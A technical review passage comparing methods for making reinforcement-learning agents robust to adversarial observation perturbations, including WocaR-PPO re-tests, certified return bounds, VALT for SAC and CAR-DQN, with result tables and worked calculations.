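Nakanishi and colleagues used the original developers' code for each PPO method. They trained eight agents per method and robot, selected the median one, and ran it for 20 episodes under each attack. They used the attacks from 2022 and added PGD against the agent's critic. They also trained SA-RL and PA-AD attackers with SAC as well as PPO. They used about seventy PPO training runs to find the strongest attacker, and four SAC runs for each type of attack.

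The table gives the new worst scores. Nakanishi and colleagues call the smoothness-regularised agent Robust-PPO, but it uses the same regulariser as SA-PPO.

| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 871 | 540 | −128 | −404 |
| SA-PPO | 1,528 | 281 | 2,839 | 3,196 |
| ATLA | 1,806 | 2,359 | 3,504 | 2,408 |
| PA-ATLA | 1,020 | 1,625 | 3,235 | 2,700 |
| WocaR-PPO | 1,575 | 3,791 | 1,566 | −637 |

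On Walker2d, WocaR-PPO beat the next best method by more than 1,400 points and did better than it had in 2022. On HalfCheetah it beat only ordinary PPO, and on Ant it came last. On Hopper it scored 231 points below ATLA, but both agents' scores varied so widely between episodes that this gap is only weak evidence that ATLA is better.

The re-test also changed the order of the other methods. PA-ATLA had beaten ATLA on every robot in 2022, but in 2025 ATLA was ahead on three of the four. No PPO method led on more than two robots.

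Both groups introduced new methods, so both had an interest in how their methods compared with others. However, Nakanishi and colleagues' methods use SAC, so the ranking among PPO agents mattered less to their case.

### Possible reasons for the difference

WocaR-PPO's decline is partly due to the wider set of attacks used in 2025. To isolate this effect, the table restricts the 2025 results to the five types of attack used in 2022, with the SA-RL and PA-AD attackers trained by PPO.

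| Robot | Worst score in 2022 | 2025, same types of attack | 2025, all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,390 | 1,575 | 1,575 |
| Walker2d | 2,722 | 3,791 | 3,791 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,269 | 2,630 | 1,566 |
| Ant | 3,164 | 896 | −637 |

The SAC-trained attackers account for about 40 per cent of the fall on HalfCheetah and on Ant. The rest must come from differences in the agents or in how well each group tuned its attackers.

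WocaR-PPO also ranks first on Walker2d because of the same SAC-trained attackers. Under the 2022 types of attack, SA-PPO's worst score there was 3,967, slightly above WocaR-PPO's 3,791. The SAC-trained attackers cut SA-PPO's score to 281, but WocaR-PPO still scored more than 4,100 against them.

On HalfCheetah, the new WocaR agent's natural return (its return without an attacker) was only 4,388, compared with 6,032 in 2022. Its return under the learned attacks also varied much more between episodes, with a standard deviation of more than 1,000, compared with less than 200 in 2022. Training had evidently produced a different kind of agent, and stronger attackers cannot explain that. On Ant, the natural returns were almost the same (5,501 and 5,596), so the new agent was weaker only under attack.

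Nakanishi and colleagues gave the other methods an LSTM (a network with memory) wherever the published code offered one, but ran WocaR-PPO without one. They suggest that the LSTM made their SA-PPO agents more robust than those in earlier papers.

In 2021 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, adding an LSTM to ATLA agents without a regulariser raised the worst score by 248 on Hopper, 315 on HalfCheetah and 683 on Ant. In the re-test, WocaR-PPO trailed ATLA by 231, 1,938 and 3,045 on the same robots. Gains of the 2021 size would close the gap on Hopper but not on HalfCheetah or Ant, though this is only a rough guide to how much memory might help.

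Memory may help more when combined with smoothing, which both ATLA and WocaR-PPO used on HalfCheetah and Ant in the re-test. This might explain why SA-PPO did much better on Ant with an LSTM in the re-test than it did without one in 2022. But Nakanishi and colleagues also tuned the regulariser themselves, so the LSTM may account for only part of the improvement.

It is also unclear whether the 2022 WocaR agents had memory, because Liang and colleagues describe their networks inconsistently. If they did, the re-test used a weaker version of the method, since it left out the LSTM. Otherwise, the missing LSTM gave the 2025 rivals an advantage but cannot explain why WocaR-PPO's own scores fell.

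Training length also differed on the three smaller robots, where WocaR-PPO trained for 2 million steps and ordinary PPO and SA-PPO trained for 5 million. The shorter training may have hurt WocaR-PPO's performance on HalfCheetah. But it did worst on Ant, where all three methods trained for 10 million steps, more than the 7.5 million Liang and colleagues list for WocaR-PPO.

The groups also tuned the methods to different degrees. Nakanishi and colleagues adjusted SA-PPO's regulariser and several of PA-ATLA's settings, but ran WocaR-PPO with the settings from the WocaR paper. Those settings may not have suited a network without an LSTM if Liang and colleagues chose them for a network with one.

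The role of chance is harder to assess. Averaging over only 20 episodes does not explain the gap of almost 2,000 points on HalfCheetah, because the standard error of WocaR-PPO's worst score was only about 240. But training runs can also differ, and the score tables include just one agent from each set of eight or thirty. Liang and colleagues plot learning curves from 20 runs, in which WocaR-PPO often finishes highest, but these runs used their own training set-up.

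Training WocaR-PPO with and without an LSTM and attacking both versions in the same way would test the memory explanation, but neither paper does this. The re-test supports WocaR-PPO's lead over co-trained attackers on Walker2d, but not on the other three robots.

### How many steps WocaR saves

WocaR-PPO could be worthwhile even if it is not always more robust, because it needs fewer environment steps to train than ATLA. Both papers report this, but they give different step counts for ATLA. The table shows the counts in millions.

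| Method | Hopper, 2022 | Hopper, 2025 | Ant, 2022 | Ant, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 2 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| ATLA and PA-ATLA | 5 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| WocaR-PPO | 2 | 2 | 7.5 | 10 |

The doubling for ATLA almost certainly comes from counting the attacker's steps. Liang and colleagues report that 976 iterations of ordinary PPO took 2 million steps, or about 2,050 steps per iteration. They trained ATLA for 2,441 iterations on Hopper. At one batch per iteration, this gives

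$$2{,}441\times2{,}048\approx5.0\text{ million steps}$$

But each iteration of ATLA also collects a second batch for the attacker, so the total is about 10 million steps, which matches the figure in the 2025 paper. Nakanishi and colleagues also state that the attacker in their own hybrid of SAC and PPO used 2,048 × 2,441 steps in addition to the agent's.

On this reading, the 2022 paper understates how many steps WocaR saves. On Hopper, WocaR-PPO used a fifth of the steps that ATLA needed, rather than two-fifths. On Ant, it used either 38 or 50 per cent of ATLA's total, depending on which of two figures is right. Liang and colleagues list 7.5 million steps for WocaR-PPO in a table, but write elsewhere that it trained for as long as ordinary PPO, which took 10 million.

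Liang and colleagues also compared the methods after equal numbers of steps: 2 million for the three smaller robots and 7.5 million for Ant. These are the worst scores:

| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIAL-PPO | 1,036 | 1,078 | 2,197 | 157 |
| ATLA | 1,135 | 1,544 | 1,856 | −349 |
| PA-ATLA | 1,458 | 1,987 | 3,085 | 1,765 |
| WocaR-PPO | 2,390 | 2,722 | 4,269 | 3,164 |

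Shorter training hurt PA-ATLA most on Ant, where WocaR-PPO's lead grew from 178 to 1,399 points. It made little difference on Hopper. On Walker2d, ATLA's worst score was higher after 2 million steps than after 5 million, although its scores under the other four attacks were lower.

If the step counts in this comparison also leave out the attacker's steps, ATLA and PA-ATLA had twice as many interactions with the environment as WocaR-PPO and still did worse. The result is strong evidence for WocaR's sample efficiency if WocaR's scores can be reproduced. On HalfCheetah, however, the re-tested WocaR agent's worst score after 2 million steps was 1,566, below even ATLA's 1,856 in this table.

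### How many hours it saves

WocaR-PPO reduces training time by a smaller proportion than training steps, because each step requires more computation. Liang and colleagues timed the methods on the same type of graphics card.

| Method | Hours on Hopper | Hours on Ant |
|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 3.0 | 8.9 |
| RADIAL-PPO | 3.2 | 10.2 |
| ATLA | 5.6 | 12.8 |
| PA-ATLA | 5.2 | 12.3 |
| WocaR-PPO | 2.3 | 8.7 |

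On Hopper, WocaR-PPO took less than half as long to train as either method with a co-trained attacker. On Ant, it took about 30 per cent less time than those methods but only 12 minutes less than SA-PPO, even though it used a quarter fewer steps. It took 1.16 hours per million steps, compared with 0.89 for SA-PPO. At that rate, training WocaR-PPO for 10 million steps would take 11.6 hours, which is longer than SA-PPO or RADIAL-PPO took and only about 6 per cent less than PA-ATLA.

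Liang and colleagues write in their text that WocaR-PPO needed 4 hours on Ant and the ATLA methods at least 7, but their table lists 8.7 hours and more than 12. On Hopper, WocaR-PPO was faster than SA-PPO over the same number of steps, even though it also trains an extra critic. The difference may come from how each program computes its regulariser. On Atari, WocaR-DQN took 18 hours, an hour more than RADIAL-DQN and about half as long as SA-DQN.

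The value of saving steps depends on how long each step takes. Simulated steps are fast, so the extra computation can cancel out much of the benefit. On a physical robot that takes 20 actions a second, avoiding 8 million steps would save about 111 hours of operation, far more than a few hours of computing.

Testing can also take more computation than training. WocaR trains agents without an attacker, but Liang and colleagues still needed many attackers to test them. They trained each PA-AD attacker for Atari on 5 million frames, nearly as many as the 6 million they used to train an agent. For the robots, they trained 100 attackers of each learned type.

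### Certified lower bounds on the return

An attack gives only an upper bound on an agent's worst-case return, so a better attacker might still push the re-tested WocaR-PPO agent on Walker2d below 3,791. For example, the SA-PPO agent on Walker2d would have looked safe if Nakanishi and colleagues had trained attackers only with PPO.

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that the return cannot fall below a certain value under any permitted attack. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) reviews the main certification methods and extends one of them.

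Some methods certify one decision at a time. CARRL, from 2020, computes a guaranteed lower bound on each action's $Q$-value over all permitted observations and takes the action with the highest bound. Liang and colleagues object that such bounds leave out the effect of attacks on later states.

CROP, from 2022, can also certify the total reward. One of its procedures follows each branch of actions that an attacker could induce. The number of branches can grow very quickly. If an attacker has two choices at each of 20 steps, there are more than a million branches.

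Another approach adds random Gaussian noise to every observation before the agent acts. This blurs the difference between a true observation and a slightly shifted one, which limits how much an attacker can change the agent's behaviour. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the attacker shifts an observation by a vector $\delta$, the total variation distance between the noisy observations with and without the attack is

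$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}=2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{2\sigma}\right)-1$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. When the attacker shifts only the first observation, the expected return can fall by at most this distance times the range of possible returns.

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 200, the noisy agent averages 180 without an attacker, and $\sigma$ is 0.05. A shift of length 0.05 gives a distance of 0.38, so the agent is certain to average at least 103. A shift of 0.1 lowers the guarantee to 43. At 0.2 the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing because returns cannot fall below zero.

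This calculation assumes, as Li and colleagues do, that the attacker spends its entire budget on the first observation. The assumption is less restrictive than it sounds, because Kumar and colleagues showed in 2021 that, with Gaussian smoothing, a general attacker with a fixed total budget can be reduced to one of this form.

Li and colleagues estimate their bound from episodes without an attacker. They run the noisy agent, record its returns, and solve a convex optimisation problem with two unknowns to find the worst distribution of returns that the budget allows. They then run a larger batch of episodes and add a margin for sampling error, so the bound holds with at least 99 per cent probability.

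Earlier certificates of this kind covered the average return. Li and colleagues instead certify a measure that penalises variable returns:

$$\frac1\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta G}\big],\qquad \beta<0$$

An agent that always earns 10 has a value of 10 on this measure. An agent that earns 20 half the time and 2 otherwise has a higher average, 11, but with $\beta=-0.5$ its value is about 3.4. More negative values of $\beta$ penalise bad outcomes more heavily.

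The method was tested on a simulated lunar lander, a pole-balancing task and a machine-replacement problem. Training with some risk aversion generally raised the certified bound, especially for large attack budgets. Too much risk aversion lowered it again, because the agents became overly cautious. This was true even when the certificate covered the ordinary average return.

Certificates based on Gaussian noise cannot yet settle the disagreement over WocaR, because the standard robot attacks are too large for them. On Hopper, an attacker may shift each of 11 sensor readings by 0.075 at every step, and a full episode has 1,000 steps. Measured as one vector, the total shift can have a length of

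$$0.075\times\sqrt{11\times1{,}000}\approx7.9$$

With the noise level of 0.05 that Li and colleagues used for the lunar lander, the distance would be almost exactly 1 and the guarantee would be vacuous. Reducing the distance to 0.38 would require noise with a standard deviation of 7.9. The sensor readings are rescaled to have a standard deviation of about 1, so that much noise would leave the agent with very little usable information.

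## VALT: computing the attacker from the agent's own value function

Liang and colleagues built versions of WocaR-RL for PPO, A2C and DQN, but none for an off-policy algorithm with continuous actions, such as SAC. Nakanishi and colleagues tried to build one and failed. Their alternative, virtual alternative training (VALT), brings back an attacker but derives it from the agent's critic, so the attacker needs no environment steps of its own.

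### One set of values for both sides

Researchers usually solve the attacker's MDP, in which the agent's reward is reversed, by training an attacker. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, for example, freeze an agent and train a DQN to attack it. Nakanishi and colleagues avoid this training, because the attacker's action values follow directly from the agent's:

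$$Q_{\mathrm{att}}(s,\hat s)=-\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\,Q(s,a)$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the agent's action value when the attacker controls what the agent observes from the next state onwards. If the policy has no memory, averaging $Q(s,a)$ over the agent's possible actions gives the full effect of a false observation $\hat s$.

In state N of the two-route example, going forward is worth 10 and going left is worth −10. Suppose one false observation makes the agent go left with probability 0.2, and another with probability 0.7. The agent's expected values are then 6 and −4, so the attacks are worth −6 and 4 to the attacker. The trainer can compute these values from the policy and the critic, without trying either attack in the environment.

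The symmetry theorem extends this to the whole decision problem. The attacker's Bellman equation takes a maximum over attacks. Substituting the formula above and multiplying by −1 turns the maximum into a minimum and gives the agent's worst-case equation. If the agent's operator is a contraction, the attacker's is too, and the resulting value functions are negatives of each other. The theorem covers only attacker values of the form above, but the best attacker's values always have this form.

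This removes the obstacle that kept ATLA on-policy. Like WocaR-RL, VALT can reuse ordinary stored steps because it recomputes the agent's responses from the current policy.

### A softened attacker

The attacker still has to find a damaging observation. Nakanishi and colleagues make this easier by penalising attackers that concentrate on a few observations. The attacker $\nu$ minimises

$$\tilde J(\pi,\nu)=J(\pi,\nu)+\alpha_{\mathrm{ent}}\,\mathcal H(\pi\circ\nu)+\tau\,D_f(\nu\,\|\,p)$$

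where $J$ is the agent's expected return and $\mathcal H$ is SAC's bonus for random actions. The last term measures how far the attacker departs from a prior distribution $p$, which is uniform over the permitted ball. The attacker therefore still cannot exceed the attack radius. The temperature $\tau$ sets the size of the penalty, and $D_f$ can be any of a family of measures of the difference between two distributions.

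If $D_f$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the best attacker has a closed form. Let $V(s,\hat s)$ be the agent's expected value in state $s$ when it sees $\hat s$, including the entropy bonus. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to 1, gives

$$\nu^*(\hat s\mid s)=\frac{p(\hat s\mid s)\,e^{-V(s,\hat s)/\tau}}{Z(s)}$$

where $Z(s)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this attacker back into the objective gives the soft worst-case value:

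$$V_{\mathrm{soft}}(s)=-\tau\log\sum_{\hat s}p(\hat s\mid s)\,e^{-V(s,\hat s)/\tau}$$

Suppose two observations are possible, leading to values of 10 and 0, and the prior gives each a probability of one half. At a temperature of 5, their weights are $e^{-2}\approx0.135$ and 1. The attacker chooses the worse observation with probability $1/1.135\approx0.88$, so the agent's expected value is about 1.2. The penalty adds about 1.6, which brings the soft value to about 2.8.

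| Temperature | Probability of the worse observation | Expected value | Soft value, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Over 0.999 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 1.19 | 2.83 |
| 20 | 0.62 | 3.78 | 4.38 |
| Approaching infinity | 0.50 | 5 | 5 |

As the temperature approaches zero, the attacker always picks the worst observation for the agent, as in the standard worst-case equation. As the temperature grows without bound, the attacker adds random noise.

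Nakanishi and colleagues prove that the operator with the soft value is a contraction. The target in their implementation leaves out the penalty and uses the expected value, so the proof does not apply to it. The proof requires the agent's value to rise when the value under any observation rises, which is true of the soft value but not of the expected value. For example, if the better observation's value rises from 10 to 11, the attacker chooses it less often, and the expected value falls from 1.19 to 1.10. The update is still a contraction while the attacker stays fixed, because it is then ordinary policy evaluation.

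### VALT-EPS and VALT-SOFT

The closed form gives the relative weight of each observation, but it is hard to sample from when an observation has 17 or 111 coordinates. VALT has two versions, which approximate the attacker differently.

VALT-EPS starts from a different divergence, for which the best attacker puts a sharp peak of probability on the worst observation and spreads the rest almost evenly. The method replaces this distribution with a simple mixture. With probability $\kappa$ the attacker shows the worst observation a gradient search can find, and otherwise it draws one at random from the ball. The search takes two steps from a random starting point and uses the average of SAC's two critics. During training, $\kappa$ rises from 0 to 1.

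In the example, a $\kappa$ of 0.76 also gives the worse observation a probability of 0.88. If the two values were 10 and 9, the mixture would still choose the worse observation with probability 0.88, but the KL attacker would choose it with probability 0.55, because it concentrates on the worse observation only when the values differ substantially.

When $\kappa$ reaches 1, VALT-EPS estimates almost the same quantity as WocaR's worst-attack critic. VALT-EPS searches over observations instead of first bounding the actions, so its main source of error is an incomplete search rather than loose bounds.

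VALT-SOFT trains a network to imitate the KL attacker. The network takes a true state $s$ from the replay store and outputs a distribution over false observations. Its loss is

$$\mathbb E_{\hat s\sim\nu_\psi,\ a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)}\Big[\tau\log\nu_\psi(\hat s\mid s)+Q(s,a)-\alpha_{\mathrm{ent}}\log\pi(a\mid\hat s)\Big]$$

where $\nu_\psi$ is the attacker network and $Q$ is the lower of the two critics' estimates. The first term keeps the attacker's choices spread out, and the second rewards it for inducing actions with low values. Every 1,000 or 2,000 environment steps, the trainer resets the network and fits it again from scratch, because an attacker that keeps training may settle into one local solution.

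VALT-SOFT does train an attacker in the everyday sense, since a second network learns to harm the agent and then stays fixed while the agent trains against it. But the attacker has no reinforcement-learning problem of its own, because it learns no critic and collects no separate experience. Like SAC's policy network, it learns from the critic's gradients, so it is in effect a second policy network that shares the agent's critic but has the opposite objective. The attacker can be only as good as that critic and would miss any weakness the critic has missed, whereas an ATLA attacker learns from actual returns whether its attacks work.

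### Training the policy on false observations

VALT also changes how the policy learns. For a stored state $s$, the trainer draws a false observation $\hat s$ from the attacker, lets the policy choose an action on seeing $\hat s$, and uses the critic to score that action in the true state:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{\hat s\sim\nu(\cdot\mid s),\ a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)}\big[Q(s,a)-\alpha_{\mathrm{ent}}\log\pi(a\mid\hat s)\big]$$

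WocaR's policy loss instead scores the actions the agent takes when it sees the true state. The smoothness regulariser handles the agent's response to false observations.

Nakanishi and colleagues prove that this kind of update improves the policy in every state against a fixed attacker. The proof assumes that the agent can shift its policy towards the best actions in each true state separately, which is impossible if the attacker shows it the same observation in several states. In the three-state ring from the state-adversarial MDP, an attacker that always shows state 1 forces the agent to behave identically in all three states, although it should move on in the first and stay in the other two. The theorem also does not cover an attacker that responds to the new policy, so the cycles that can trap ATLA remain possible.

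### Why WocaR failed in SAC

Nakanishi and colleagues built WocaR-SAC by adding WocaR's worst-attack critic to SAC. They tried two ways of including the critic in the policy loss and three final weights. Both ways worked on two small balancing tasks and early in training on the four robots. But as the attack radius grew, training collapsed on all four, and even the natural return fell sharply. Tighter bounds on the reachable actions did not prevent this, so loose bounds are probably not the main cause.

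They hypothesise that the policy is never trained to respond to attacks. When the radius grows, false observations can induce worse actions, and the worst-attack critic lowers its estimates. The policy update does not correct those responses, so the estimates keep falling. In the extreme case, the critic would estimate the return of a robot that the attacker controls completely.

An experiment with VALT on Ant supports this explanation. Nakanishi and colleagues removed the attacker from either the critic's target or the policy update. The table gives natural returns and worst scores without a smoothness regulariser.

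| Version | VALT-EPS, natural | VALT-EPS, worst | VALT-SOFT, natural | VALT-SOFT, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 6,251 | 741 | 3,293 | 74 |
| No attacker in critic's target | 6,318 | 1,128 | 4,917 | 157 |
| No attacker in policy update | 3 | −10 | 993 | −795 |

Without an attacker in the policy update, the VALT-EPS agent could no longer walk even when it was not attacked. Removing the attacker from the critic's target did no harm when the regulariser was off, but with the regulariser on it lowered the worst score from 1,487 to 1,155 for VALT-EPS and from 2,757 to 1,398 for VALT-SOFT. A pessimistic critic therefore seems to help only once the policy can cope with attacks.

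The hypothesis leaves it unclear whether the complete WocaR method would fail in SAC. The two policy losses given for WocaR-SAC contain no smoothness regulariser, and neither do the collapsed VALT versions in the table. If the experiments followed the printed losses, they show that the worst-attack critic fails in SAC without smoothing, and the complete method might have trained successfully. Off-policy learning alone cannot explain the failure, since WocaR-DQN is off-policy and trained successfully on Atari.

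### Results with SAC

Nakanishi and colleagues compared VALT with three other SAC agents. Robust-SAC adds the smoothness regulariser from SA-PPO. SAC-PPO is an off-policy counterpart of ATLA that trains a SAC agent alongside a PPO attacker. On Ant, the attacker uses the PA-AD technique. The tests used the same attacks as the group's re-test of PPO agents, except that PGD targeted SAC's action-value critics. The table gives the worst scores.

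| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 2,979 | 337 | −51 | −1,953 |
| Robust-SAC | 2,947 | 5,180 | 2,026 | 68 |
| SAC-PPO | 3,198 | 1,343 | 1,823 | −354 |
| VALT-EPS | 3,212 | 3,442 | 4,647 | 1,487 |
| VALT-SOFT | 2,986 | 4,981 | 3,584 | 2,757 |

VALT's advantage is clearest on HalfCheetah and Ant, where the attack radius is largest. On HalfCheetah, VALT-EPS more than doubled Robust-SAC's score, though its natural return was 6,027, compared with 10,985 for ordinary SAC. On Ant, VALT-SOFT was the best SAC agent and kept a natural return of 6,719, slightly above ordinary SAC's. But the smoothness-trained PPO agent in the same study had a worst score of 3,196 on Ant, though it trained for 10 million steps and VALT for 3 million.

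The methods differed little on Hopper, because ordinary SAC was already robust there. On Walker2d, Robust-SAC scored higher than both versions of VALT. Its lead of 199 points over VALT-SOFT is well within the sampling error of 20 episodes, but its lead of 1,738 over VALT-EPS is about three standard errors. Estimating long-run consequences brought no measurable benefit on that robot.

The choice of reported agents also favoured VALT. Nakanishi and colleagues trained it with and without the regulariser, and for each robot they put the version with the higher worst score in their main table. For Walker2d they reported the version without the regulariser. With it, VALT-EPS scored 323 and VALT-SOFT 2,838. If VALT had always used the regulariser, it would still have led on HalfCheetah and Ant but would have lost by much more on Walker2d.

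In four of the eight VALT results, the most damaging attack was PGD on the agent's own critic. On Ant it did more harm than any learned attacker. VALT's critic has learned how an attack unfolds over time, so it is useful to an attacker who can read it. When Nakanishi and colleagues removed the attacker from the critic's target in VALT-EPS with the regulariser, PGD became much weaker on Ant, where the agent scored 3,462, but a learned attacker still cut the return to 1,155. A deployed agent does not need its critic, so its owner could withhold the critic from attackers.

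SAC-PPO's weak results are surprising, since it trains against a real attacker with millions of steps of experience. Nakanishi and colleagues suggest that the two learners did not stay in balance, and that VALT's penalty makes the game easier to solve. With the penalty, the goal of training is a quantal response equilibrium, in which a player favours better options without always choosing the best. This could explain VALT-SOFT's results, but it applies less clearly to VALT-EPS, which ends training with $\kappa=1$, when its attacker always aims for the worst observation.

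The group that developed VALT also tuned the methods it was compared with, so an independent comparison would help. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) brought 17 robust reinforcement-learning methods into one library and tested them under 273 perturbation settings, but it included neither VALT nor WocaR.

### How much the agent should practise under attack

VALT also distorts observations while the agent gathers data. This requires no extra steps, but it departs from WocaR's principle of never attacking the agent in the environment. VALT-SOFT uses its attacker network for this, while VALT-EPS uses random noise because a gradient search at every step would be too slow. Nakanishi and colleagues varied the share of attacked data for VALT-SOFT on HalfCheetah without the regulariser and on Ant with it.

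| Attacked data | HalfCheetah, natural | HalfCheetah, worst | Ant, natural | Ant, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,083 | 1,290 | 6,062 | 40 |
| Half | 7,782 | 2,660 | 6,719 | 2,757 |
| All | 6,100 | 3,329 | 6,069 | 2,908 |

When trained only on unattacked data, the Ant agent lost nearly all its return under attack, even though both its critic and its policy update assumed an attacker. WocaR-RL relies on its critic to generalise to states that arise only under attack, and these results suggest that on some robots the critic does not generalise well enough.

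With constant attacks on Ant, three of eight training runs got stuck in poor behaviour, compared with the usual two. Starting with a temperature of 1,000 and lowering it to 4 made training stable in every run and raised the worst score to 3,022.

Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, instead adjust the strength of the attack in each state. In their example, a strong attack on a narrow bridge teaches the agent to avoid it if there is another way across. If there is none, the same attack makes the task impossible and the agent learns nothing. They therefore limit attacks so that an agent that adapts can still earn at least the worst-case value plus a chosen fraction of the gap between it and the unattacked value. If those values are 0 and 10 and the fraction is 0.3, the agent must still be able to earn 3. They choose the strength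 using a critic trained on attacks of many sizes. Agents trained with intermediate fractions were more robust than those trained with attacks of fixed or random radius, and they still performed well without attacks. VALT-SOFT's attacker does nearly the opposite, since it concentrates most where an attack would harm the agent most.

### Fewer steps, more hours

Both versions of VALT trained for as many steps as ordinary SAC: 0.5 million on Hopper, 1.5 million on Walker2d, 1 million on HalfCheetah and 3 million on Ant, between a quarter and three-quarters of the steps WocaR-PPO used. Training SAC-PPO's attacker took about 5 million steps on top of the agent's own, or 10 million on Ant.

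VALT needed fewer environment steps than ATLA but more computing time. On Ant, VALT-SOFT took 31 hours and VALT-EPS 30, compared with 12.8 for ordinary SAC, 23.4 for Robust-SAC and 47.9 for SAC-PPO. Liang and colleagues had trained ATLA on the same robot in 12.8 hours, and Nakanishi and colleagues' own timings for PPO methods agreed with the published ones. VALT is slower because SAC updates its networks after every environment step, and VALT adds a gradient search or an attacker network to that work. In a fast simulator, ATLA finishes sooner even though it needs 20 million steps. On a physical robot, avoiding 17 million steps would far outweigh the extra computing.

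VALT does not transfer easily to PPO because PPO estimates values from the rewards of several consecutive steps, while VALT's worst-case estimate is computed one step ahead and uses the critic for the rest. Nakanishi and colleagues only sketch an extension to games with discrete actions. A DQN version of VALT-EPS would resemble WocaR-DQN, but with a single $Q$ network whose target includes the worst case.

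## CAR-DQN: when the robust policy and the ordinary optimal policy agree

WocaR-RL and VALT both build an attacker into the agent's value estimates, and both sometimes give up natural return for robustness. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that neither the attacker nor the loss of return is necessary if small perturbations never change which action is best, because an ordinary optimal policy is then also the most robust one. They attribute trained agents' failures under attack to the fact that the agents only approximate that policy, and that ordinary training allows errors that leave them vulnerable. Their method, the consistent adversarial robust deep Q-network (CAR-DQN), changes how DQN measures its errors and doesn't use a worst-attack critic.

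### The consistency assumption

Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then playing as well as possible without an attacker. Some of the observations an attacker may show in state $s$ call for the same best action as $s$ itself. Li and colleagues call this set the intrinsic neighbourhood:

$$B^*(s)=\big\{\hat s\in B(s):\ \arg\max_a Q^*(\hat s,a)=\arg\max_a Q^*(s,a)\big\}$$

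The consistency assumption is that $B^*(s)=B(s)$ in every state. In the example of the car that should brake within 20 metres of an obstacle, the attacker can shift the car's reading by one metre, so the equality fails between 19 and 21 metres and holds elsewhere.

If the assumption holds everywhere, the policy $\pi^*$ that always takes the best action under $Q^*$ responds to every permitted false observation as it would to the true state. Its worst-case value therefore equals its natural value, $V^*$. No other policy $\pi$ can do better, because

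$$\tilde V_\pi(s)\ \le\ V_\pi(s)\ \le\ V^*(s)$$

The first inequality holds because an attacker can always choose to show the true state. So $\pi^*$ is optimal under attack in every state at once. Zhang and colleagues proved that such a policy may not exist, but their three-state ring violates the assumption made here, because the attacker can show the agent a state with a different optimal action.

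Li and colleagues prove the result through an operator:

$$(\mathcal T_{\mathrm{car}}Q)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}\Big[\min_{\hat s\in B(s')}Q\big(s',\arg\max_{a'}Q(\hat s,a')\big)\Big]$$

This is WocaR's worst-attack operator for a policy that always follows the current table $Q$. Under the assumption, $Q^*$ is a fixed point. But the operator is not a contraction, because changing the table also changes which actions the attacker can cause. Suppose that in state X going forward is worth 10 and going left is worth 0. The attacker can make the agent see state Y instead, where the table's values are 1.00 for forward and 0.99 for left. Raising the value for left by 0.02 makes the agent go left when it sees Y, so the worst value in X drops from 10 to 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, this change of 0.02 in the table changes the operator's output by 9.

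Applying the operator repeatedly may therefore not converge to $Q^*$. Li and colleagues prove that, in environments with smooth rewards and transitions, the iterates get within a distance of $Q^*$ proportional to the attack radius. CAR-DQN avoids the problem by training with the ordinary Bellman target.

### Where the assumption fails

Li and colleagues prove that every exception lies within the attack radius of a tie between best actions or a jump in $Q^*$. They estimate that the exceptions fill about $\epsilon^d$ of a state space with $d$ coordinates, a tiny share when $d$ is large. Their proof supports this estimate only if $Q^*$ is continuous and ties occur at a finite number of points. More often, ties form a surface between regions where different actions are best. The exceptions then form a layer along that surface, and the layer's volume shrinks only in proportion to $\epsilon$.

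With a radius of 0.075, a single tie point in the middle of an 11-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 makes less than a billionth of the cube exceptional, but a flat boundary through the middle makes 15 per cent of it exceptional. Volume is also a poor guide to how often an agent meets these states. The car, for example, passes through the exceptional band every time it approaches an obstacle.

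How much a failure costs depends on how sharply values change. Suppose each action's value changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. If the attacker shows $\hat s$ in state $s$, the best action at $\hat s$ can be worse than the best action at $s$ by at most $2L\epsilon$, since each of the two values shifts by at most $L\epsilon$. Over an episode, the ordinary optimal policy loses at most

$$\frac{2L\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

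which is $200L\epsilon$ at $\gamma=0.99$. If $L$ is small, the policy is nearly robust even where the assumption fails. Where values jump, the bound gives no protection.

Whether the two-route example violates the assumption depends on why an attacker can make the agent go left in N. If going left isn't the right action for any permitted observation, the agent is making a mistake. In that case the assumption can hold, and training can correct the mistake, which makes "near" the better route under attack too.

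Now suppose "near" leads with equal probability to N or to a state M, where the rewards for going forward and left are reversed. Without an attacker, "near" is still worth 9. But an attacker can make either state look like the other, so the agent can see the same image in both, and its average reward there is then zero whatever it does. "Far" guarantees 5.4. The ordinary optimal policy therefore goes near, while the robust policy goes far and has a natural return 1.8 lower.

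*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the assumption with a restriction on the attacker, who may show the agent only observations from $B^*(s)$. The theorem then holds in any task, but only against this weaker attacker. In the example, this attacker could not make N look like M, although a real one could.

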